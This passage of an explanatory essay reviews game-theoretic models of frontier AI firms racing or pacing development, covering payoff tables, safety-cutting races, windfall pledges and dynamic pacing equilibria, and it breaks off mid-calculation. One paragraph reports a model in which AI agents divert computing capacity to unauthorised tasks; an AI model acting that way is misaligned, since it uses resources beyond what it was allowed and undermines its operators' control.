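# Will competing firms restrain frontier AI? Economic models of the race and of regulation for social welfare

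## The claim and the concepts behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies develop them and compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. If one company loses control of a system, or releases one that others can use to cause mass harm, the damage could reach its rivals and people who are not customers of any of them. Economists and game theorists have asked whether profit-seeking firms in this position will slow down or spend on safety voluntarily, and whether a government can make them.

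The claim is pessimistic about both voluntary restraint and regulation. A firm that develops AI faster keeps the gains, which are earlier revenue and a better market position, but bears only part of the added risk. The rest falls on rivals and the public. So even a firm that would prefer a slower industry speeds up, and it has the same reason to work around a regulator who wants it to slow down. Racing here means developing as fast as a firm can, or at the speed most profitable for it. Pacing means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match.

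When the heads of several AI companies spoke in favor of pacing in September 2026, they faced the problem that *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The paper adds that rivals sometimes hold back together if all of them stand to lose from the same disaster. The claim could therefore be false, depending on the size of the risk and the gains from being first.

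### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

The debate about firms goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time. Formal models of AI races already existed, but this paper raised a question that any account of racing has to answer: why don't drug makers, who also gain a great deal from getting to market early, compete by skipping safety work until their products are barely worth having?

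They answer that drug makers face consequences for unsafe products. Regulators keep these products off the market, courts award damages, and customers and their doctors stop buying. These pressures raise the "bottom" to a level of safety that regulators and consumers generally accept, though firms still race above that level. Askell and her co-authors offer this as the most plausible explanation but give no data for it. In a note, they concede that something else may protect established industries and might also protect AI. For instance, seeking a large technical lead may be a poor strategy in most technology races.

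They expect all three pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay less for a riskier one. The developer may not know either, since neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are hard to predict. A court cannot take more from a company than the company has, so the company has little reason to worry about the very largest losses. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and AI companies can easily relocate. Unsafe products can also harm people who never bought them. The paper's example is a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to buy the car.

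There was little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, but a partial regulatory floor now exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, a framework act in South Korea, and California's SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. The report says these laws are too recent to assess in detail how they affect actual risk, and it still lists relocation to avoid stricter rules as an open problem.

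The argument also depends on a first-mover advantage, meaning extra profit from developing or deploying before rivals. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may not exist. A late entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes with customers and wait until the rules are clear, and some studies of other markets find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies seek only profit, though they do not find this plausible.

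### Hazard, externality, contest and equilibrium

Most of the models express risk as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added up over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. This difference hardly matters for small risks, but it does for large ones. A hazard of 5 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.6 and a probability of about 45 percent.

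An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the decision. Suppose three equal firms would all lose everything in a catastrophe, and one of them speeds up and adds to the hazard. That firm counts the danger to its own business, which is a third of the combined loss, and ignores the other two thirds, which are the hazard externality. Unlike a polluting factory, which may suffer nothing from its own smoke, an AI firm in these models would be ruined by the catastrophe too, so it has a selfish reason for some caution. That reason weakens as the number of firms grows, because each firm bears a smaller share of the combined loss.

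Rivalry over a prize is a separate force. A contest is a competition for something, such as market leadership, that one firm can win only at the expense of others. In Gan's version, the odds of winning depend only on the differences between the firms' arrival dates. Each firm will make sacrifices for a head start, but if all of them do so and arrive a month earlier, their odds stay the same and they all face more danger.

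A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every firm. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the others to do. A race to the bottom is an equilibrium in which competition leads firms to take more risk than they would jointly choose.

### Two firms and two different games

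In the table below, firms A and B each choose to pace or to race. The entries are invented expected profits, with A's listed first, and they account for the risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends heavily on T, the profit a firm earns if it races while the other paces.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, T |
| **A races** | T, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let T be 4. If B paces, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium.

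Now let T be 2.5, perhaps because a lone racer brings on more of the danger itself or because being first is worth less. If B races, A should still race. But if B paces, A should pace too, since 3 beats 2.5. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are now both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt the others. A's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) from pacing and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so pacing is better when p is above two thirds. With T at 4, racing is always better, even if A is certain that B will pace.

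In the stag hunt, a regulator who wants both firms to pace may only need to make each confident that the other will, for example through inspections whose results both can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence doesn't help on its own, because a firm has the most to gain from racing when it knows its rival is pacing. The regulator has to change the payoffs and keep them changed. With these numbers, that takes a fine on racing of more than 1. A fine of 0.5 doesn't deter racing in the prisoner's dilemma, since a lone racer still earns 3.5. In the stag hunt, the same fine cuts the confidence a firm needs in order to pace from two thirds to one third.

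The effect of a rule also depends on which firms it covers. Suppose the regulator can fine only A, because B is abroad, and sets the fine at 1.5. A paces in both games. In the stag hunt, B then paces too, so a rule that binds one firm slows both. In the prisoner's dilemma, B keeps racing and gets 4 while A gets 1, which gives A a strong reason to move abroad. The second half of the claim, that competition defeats a regulator's aims, is therefore strongest where racing alone has a high payoff and the rule does not bind every firm.

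Askell and colleagues point out in a note that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but only some changes that solve the stag hunt solve the prisoner's dilemma. They add that when the same firms interact repeatedly, fear of retaliation and hope of reciprocity can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

Writers disagree about which game describes competition over AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma for rival states but disputes that it applies, arguing that racing raises the risks to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race. Both views rest on judgments about payoffs that nobody has measured.

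Mutual pacing may not even be the better outcome for the firms. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 a round for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe players therefore do better than two safe ones unless they suffer a final loss, and the game is a dilemma only because the risk of that loss builds up with unsafe play. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss. Mutual safety gives the higher expected payoff only when the risk exceeds about 13 percent. Below that, the two players would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement.

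### Two gaps that are easily confused

As that last case shows, talk of "the race" tends to blur two different gaps. The first is between what firms choose separately and the joint-profit benchmark, which is what they would choose to maximise their combined profit. Competition creates this gap, which is the difference between 2 each and 3 each in the table, and a merger would close it. The second gap is between joint profit and social welfare, which also includes the interests of consumers and bystanders, and it would remain after a merger. In the experiment's game, a monopolist who faced a 5 percent risk would race, since 95 percent of 68 is more than 59. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who looks after everyone's welfare, might well refuse, because the risk also falls on people with no share in the profits.

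*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) isolates this second gap by modelling a single firm, with no rivals, that deploys AI and may suffer a security breach. The planner maximises the firm's profit minus e·p·L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the loss, and e is the size of the harm to outsiders relative to that loss. Whenever e is above zero, the planner never deploys more AI than the firm does, and sometimes deploys less.

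In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition alone can lead firms to deploy AI too early for society, even where a joint-profit maximiser would have had the right incentives. This distortion can be very large. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which firms cut safety until winning is barely worth it, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* derives a market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value.

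"Coordination" in these models usually does not mean what is best for society. Gan states that his coordinated benchmark leaves out consumer surplus and any catastrophe losses beyond the firms' own stakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of social losses.

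Competition that lowers firms' joint profit does not always hurt the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war harms firms but benefits their customers. Competition over safety can have a similar effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that buy access to one provider's language model and build competing products on it. Accidents such as toxic output or unqualified advice raise a company's costs, so a safer product gives it an edge over its rivals. These companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it can negotiate return only part of the value it creates. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that companies pay for their own accidents. Askell and her co-authors credit that condition for the good behaviour of drug makers, but doubt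 that it holds for AI.

Competing firms may build too much AI capacity or too little once prices are taken into account. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion raises the probability of a loss common to all firms, but each investor takes that probability as given. In a one-sector economy, the market can then build too much AI capacity, as one would expect from the claim. Pinter also constructs a two-sector example in which the market builds too little. More capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and the agents in that sector return to useful work. Total diversion falls, and welfare would be higher if firms had invested more.

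## One-shot races: giving up safety to arrive first

Tsoy and Pinter build their models around prices and customers. Much of the work on AI races leaves both out and studies only how much safety to give up for a better chance of arriving first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this decision that several later papers extend.

### From a lead to a level of safety

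Each team in the model has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so raising safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works safely with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels do not affect this risk.

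A team earns 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a catastrophe. For a firm that cares only about profit, 1 − e is the runner-up's profit as a share of the winner's.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, which differ by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, it earns (1 − e)s. To win, it must choose safety below s − Δ, which earns it just under s − Δ at best. It therefore accepts defeat if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ ≥ e.

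With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.1, and would do so because almost a one-in-ten chance of the prize is better than none. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 60 percent. With e at 0.2 or below, the same lead is enough for full safety.

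The original paper states this rule for the top two teams in a field of any size. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model and also shows that the follower chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety. In the example with e = 0.5, the follower chooses 0.2. The follower's corner-cutting does no direct damage because the follower loses, but it stops the leader from being any safer.

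The firms in that example race to the bottom even though both would prefer full safety, which would earn the leader 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.8 and earn nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### Sharing the prize

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a more specific measure, a pledge by firms to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The pledge takes effect only if all the competitors sign. It narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

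Suppose two firms have e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Without a pledge, the average probability of catastrophe is two thirds, and each firm expects to earn one sixth of the prize. If both pledge to donate the whole prize, and each values a donated pound at 60 percent of a pound it keeps, winning and losing are worth the same to each firm. Neither then has a reason to cut safety, and each is sure of a payoff worth 60 percent of the prize. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

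These gains depend on firms valuing the donations. If a firm loses a fraction d of its profit's value by giving the profit away (0.4 in the example), pledging a share τ reduces effective enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For a firm that cares only about its own profit, d is 1 and effective enmity stays at e, so the pledge costs the firm money without changing its safety. The clause could therefore help firms that already care about something beyond profit, provided that courts can still enforce it against a winner with enormous power.

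### More teams, and more knowledge of the field

The example took the lead as given, but in the full model Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race and cutting safety gains little, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily win. The best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so adding teams shrinks the lead and reduces safety.

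When no team knows any capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e to the team, so its expected gain is (ε/μ)·s·e. Lowering safety also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). Safety falls as the number of teams grows because a team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has little to protect by staying safe.

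In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and only weak teams take large risks. The table shows the probability of catastrophe for two and five teams, calculated from the formulas for all three cases.

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
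| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Firms can't forget what they know about their own work, so the practical choice is whether to keep capabilities private or publish them (the last two columns). Which is safer depends on the conditions. With two teams and high enmity, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. When enmity is lower and capability matters less, publishing lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

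Another exception is that adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of catastrophe falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first against more competitors.

### When knowing a rival's position helps

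Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a model of two states racing for a military technology, with AI as one of their examples. They add a measure, m, of how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each side has an equal chance of winning, whatever their scores. If one side's score is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is 73 percent at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

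More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger gain in the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. If one side learns that it is far behind, it competes less hard and both can be safer, but if the two learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically. The second effect is larger only when small differences decide the race. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous above m = 6 and safer below it.

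A regulator who wants firms to disclose their capabilities would therefore need to know how close the firms are and how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the project. On this reasoning, openness does the most good early, and exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress increase the risk. The models cover only information about capabilities, not what would happen if firms could see each other's safety measures before choosing their own.

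The paper's other historical cases fit the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper presents this as a race that better information might have prevented. All of the paper's cases involve states, however, and their fear of one another has no exact equivalent among firms.

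One of their extensions, which matters more for AI companies, drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. It counts the loser's safety too, which would matter if several firms ran dangerous tests or released similar systems. The danger rises because each side still loses as much speed by being cautious, but its caution now provides only part of the shared protection. When neither side knows its own or the other's capability and enmity is 1, safety falls by half if the winner's and loser's safety count equally.

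### Racing for something that is not worth having

In these models, safety sets a firm back in the race, but no firm runs out of money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while those put into safety lower the probability of catastrophe, which they call doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

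Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even at an expected loss. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner earns 60 and the losers nothing. The winner's expected payoff is 30 − 50 = −20, and a loser's is −50. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, since it earns zero by abstaining. But a firm that is sure somebody will build AGI would rather build it first, because −20 is better than −50. Its expected loss from catastrophe is the same whoever builds AGI, so making the catastrophe worse would not discourage it.

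*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of investment over time. It derives a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which competitors deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that a higher catastrophic risk makes this region larger. Both results depend on the assumption that a catastrophe hurts a firm equally whether the firm or a rival causes it. If the firm responsible suffered more than the others, for instance through liability, arriving first would be less attractive.

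Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also lowers the probability of doom, given that AGI arrives, if the market is below the critical size, but raises it if the market is above that size. The Harris School of Public Policy describes the safer case as one with fewer competitors, where a better-funded firm has room to spend on safety as well as capability. In markets above the critical size, firms race only because losing would be worse, which may be why they put additional resources into getting ahead.

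This complicates the case for limiting computing power, one of the most common proposals for slowing AI. In a market with few firms, a limit would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. In a crowded market, it would both delay AGI and make it safer. Dziuda suggests that a government first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the paper, consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare, but only in some environments. A government project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and, according to the university's account, would lead private firms to be more careful too.

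If one firm can credibly commit to slower, safer development, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. This is the most surprising result, because a firm that slows down alone in a prisoner's dilemma loses out. Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs show how it could work when the lead is 0.1 and e = 0.5. Without commitment, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, so it earns 0.2 and the follower earns 0.1. If the leader commits to full safety, the follower can win with a safety just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower. The probability of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to about 10 percent. The follower then earns 0.9, and the leader earns 0.45 from coming second in a race that probably avoids catastrophe.

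The promise has to be binding, however. Once the follower has chosen 0.9, the leader could slightly lower its own safety and take the whole prize, so a follower who expects this will not choose 0.9. With e = 1, the arrangement fails because the leader would earn nothing from second place.

Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that firms may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a common rule relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. This qualifies the pessimistic claim that firms' reason to race is also a reason to work around a regulator, since a firm may want to escape a rule that binds it alone but still want one that binds everyone.

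### Why two competitors may be the worst number

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Each player in his model chooses how loosely to restrict a technology that all of them are developing. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player has chosen.

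In this model, all players choose equally loose restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which no player randomises). A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. This holds even if the players differ greatly in how much they want to win. The player who values the prize most determines which levels of restriction can last, since it has the most to gain by going further, so persuading the more cautious firms to care more about safety would change nothing.

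Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone. Safer equilibria may also exist, as in the stag hunt, and Polborn notes that players would reach the best one if they moved in sequence. The quality of that best equilibrium depends on α, which measures how strongly the competition favours the strongest player. In a two-player race, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time when α = 3 and 95 percent of the time when α = 30.

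In Polborn's worked example, risk rises in proportion to looseness. If N is the number of players and v is the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe, the lowest probability of catastrophe in equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)].

If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad for the players as winning would be good, two competing players still accept a 7 percent risk of catastrophe at α = 3 and a 42 percent risk at α = 30. A single developer would accept no risk, since it would have nobody to beat.

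Adding players beyond two makes them more careful, as long as the prize's value doesn't exceed the harm from the catastrophe. At α = 3, the risk with five players is under 5 percent. With more players, slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to turn a loss into a win, but the player's own destruction is just as bad. The formula exaggerates this improvement when α is high, because it accounts only for small departures from the equilibrium. For five players at α = 30, it gives a risk of 32 percent, but at that level a player would gain by loosening its restrictions by another 5 percent. Polborn's full condition, which also covers larger departures, puts the lowest sustainable risk at about 38 percent, still below the 42 percent for two players.

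The disagreement with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* comes from different assumptions about how a new competitor affects risk. In Polborn's model, restraint uses no resources and only the least restrained player affects the risk, so another equally unrestrained player adds no danger. When firms must divide a fixed pool of resources, each newcomer takes some of it and shifts more towards speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, newcomers usually shrink the lead that lets the front-runner be careful, and in Gan's calibrated cases total risk also rises with the number of firms. The assumption that extra competitors add no danger looks hard to defend for AI, since each firm trains its own systems and could lose control of them separately. Going from one developer to two adds risk in all these models, which supports having a single project but not cutting the number of firms from five to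 two.

### What a single move leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which teams repeatedly lower their safety a little in response to each other. Their model includes only the end point of this process, so no team sees what a rival has done and responds. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes hold back for fear that breaking away would provoke their rivals, but teams in Armstrong's model have no such reason to hold back. An agreement could not last either, because no team could detect a breach and punish it.

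The leads are also fixed in advance, so a firm cannot extend its lead by investing, lose it by being careful early on, or catch up by copying the leader. Nor can it drop out, though Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that staying out might be the best choice for some competitors. They also treat decisiveness as constant, although they describe it as rising during the research on the atomic bomb. As a next step, they propose models in which decisiveness changes during the race.

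In a one-shot race, each firm chooses a single level of safety before it has built anything. Real developers learn about the dangers from the systems they already have. A non-catastrophic accident might change every firm's estimate of the risk, but in a game with one move, firms cannot adjust their safety in response.

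## Races over time: when rivals hold each other back

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Both care only about profit, and there is no government. Whether they hold AI development to a safe pace depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs set by the firms' profits and the speed of safety work.

### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm, the leader, stays at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms face the hazard of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. The hazard depends on how far the leader is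 above the threshold, whatever the follower does. If the leader pauses, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

Before a catastrophe, a firm earns profit at rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β because otherwise endless growth would have infinite value.

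Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a hazard of 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold. If two firms start level on the threshold and both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times its initial rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard adds to the discount rate and this multiple falls to 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both would rather pace.

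The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If firms discount at 30 percent a year, r = 3 makes the unit ten years. The hazard is then 9 percent a year, and racing firms' profits grow at 10 percent a year, a modest rate for a young industry. The example illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

A more realistic hazard would grow with the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unprofitable as the growing hazard does. It equals 1/R − (r − α + β), where R is the value of joint racing per unit of initial profit. In their version of the example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.41 for each unit of distance. When both firms race, it reaches 0.9 after 0.28 time units and keeps rising. Later danger counts for less because firms discount the future and may not survive to see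 it, so the effective hazard is still 0.9 and the payoffs are the same as with the constant hazard.

### Three ranges of risk

Joint racing raises the growth of the firms' profits by (1 − g)(α − β) relative to joint pacing, or 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, joint racing is worth more to both firms than joint pacing. No promise or threat can then keep them pacing permanently, because either firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival cannot go faster than full speed, so the racer's profits grow at least as fast as in a joint race, and the hazard is the same because the racer sets the frontier.

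The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is 1 in the example. It comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's speed does not change, so β does not affect the cutoff. Above the cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down, even though it loses some of its head start.

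The table shows one case from each range, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the fourth column, the leader is on the threshold and has a head start of 0.1. It paces until its rival, which always races, has caught up, and then it races too. The third column shows what the leader gets if it races throughout. All the values are multiples of the firm's initial rate of profit.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone | Equilibrium strategies |
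|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing |

If the leader slows down at a hazard of 0.9, the rival needs 0.2 time units to catch up. The leader earns 0.1504 in that time and 0.1892 from the race that follows. The total, 0.3396, is less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing throughout. But if the rival also paced after catching up, the leader would get 0.370 from slowing down. The leader's decision therefore depends on whether it expects its rival to race or pace after catching up.

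Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among AI developers that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In the example, this is true of a leader whose rival never slows down. But the game as a whole is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would slow down if it expected the other to do so.

A hazard of 0.4 is low only by the firms' standards. With a time unit of ten years, it means 4 percent a year, or about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within a decade. If the firms race forever, a catastrophe is certain eventually, but they still prefer racing because the extra growth comes sooner and they discount the future heavily. An agreement to pace would make both firms worse off, so only a change in their payoffs could close the gap between joint profit and social welfare.

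The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the range in which either outcome is possible exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. Fiercer rivalry (a larger β) lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. This makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because a joint race is worth less when the firms' gains largely cancel out.

The result for high risk doesn't guarantee that firms will hold back, even when the hazard is very high. Fudenberg and Koh compare two complete strategies, and racing in every situation fails because a firm that happened to be ahead would want to slow down. But a firm exactly level with a racing rival can't slow the frontier, since the rival advances it anyway. When they add a delay before firms see each other's progress, they find that two level firms can race in a Nash equilibrium whatever the risk.

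### How the threat of a race can prevent one

Between the two cutoffs, a firm holds back only because its rival would respond. With the hazard at 0.9, if one firm races while the other keeps pacing forever, racing is worth 1/2.4, or 0.417, to the first firm, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. But if the rival starts racing immediately, racing is worth only 0.345, so the first firm keeps pacing.

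The simplest strategy of this kind is a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one departs from the path, and then both race forever. The threat is credible in the middle range because, if one firm will race forever, the other does best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide class of profit functions, pacing can then last if and only if each firm always values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing. Below the lower cutoff, the threat does not deter racing because the firms prefer a joint race.

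Firms might still restrain themselves for a while at low risk. Fudenberg and Koh's theorem rules this out only if r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example with a hazard of 0.4, the sum is 3.4, below the threshold of 5, so the theorem doesn't exclude a temporary slowdown, even though permanent pacing is impossible.

A grim trigger also makes the firms race forever after a single lapse, even though both would gain from going back to pacing. A firm may therefore expect its rival to forgive it, and if so it has less to fear from breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing strategy avoids this problem because it depends only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. If one firm gets ahead, the other races until it has caught up. The leader can wait for it, and then both pace again.

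That recovery is possible only near the threshold. Above it, a pause leaves the firms in danger until safety catches up, and they give up growth while they wait. With a hazard of 0.9, two level firms that are more than 0.062 above the threshold do better by racing forever than by waiting. At full speed they reach that point after 0.12 time units, or about 15 months if the unit is ten years. If frontier systems are already well ahead of safety work, firms may therefore be unwilling to wait, even though they would have been willing to pace from the start.

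Faster safety work makes pacing more likely. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 moves from the middle range to the top one. Racing firms get less extra growth by outrunning the threshold. Faster safety work helps less when the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold. As g approaches the firms' full speed, racers rise above the threshold very slowly, and racing remains an equilibrium unless the hazard increases steeply enough with distance.

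Patience also helps when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later. But patient firms can also cooperate in a more dangerous way. When the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and r plus the hazard is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Each waits while the other advances, because its own turn will come. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose themselves and everyone else to a hazard that pacing would avoid.

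### Progress that a rival cannot see

The threat of retaliation works only if a firm finds out that its rival has started racing. AI companies have unreleased internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and the rival can never close this gap if both then race at full speed.

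The paper gives a formula for the value of a secret sprint but does not apply it to this example. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value comes to

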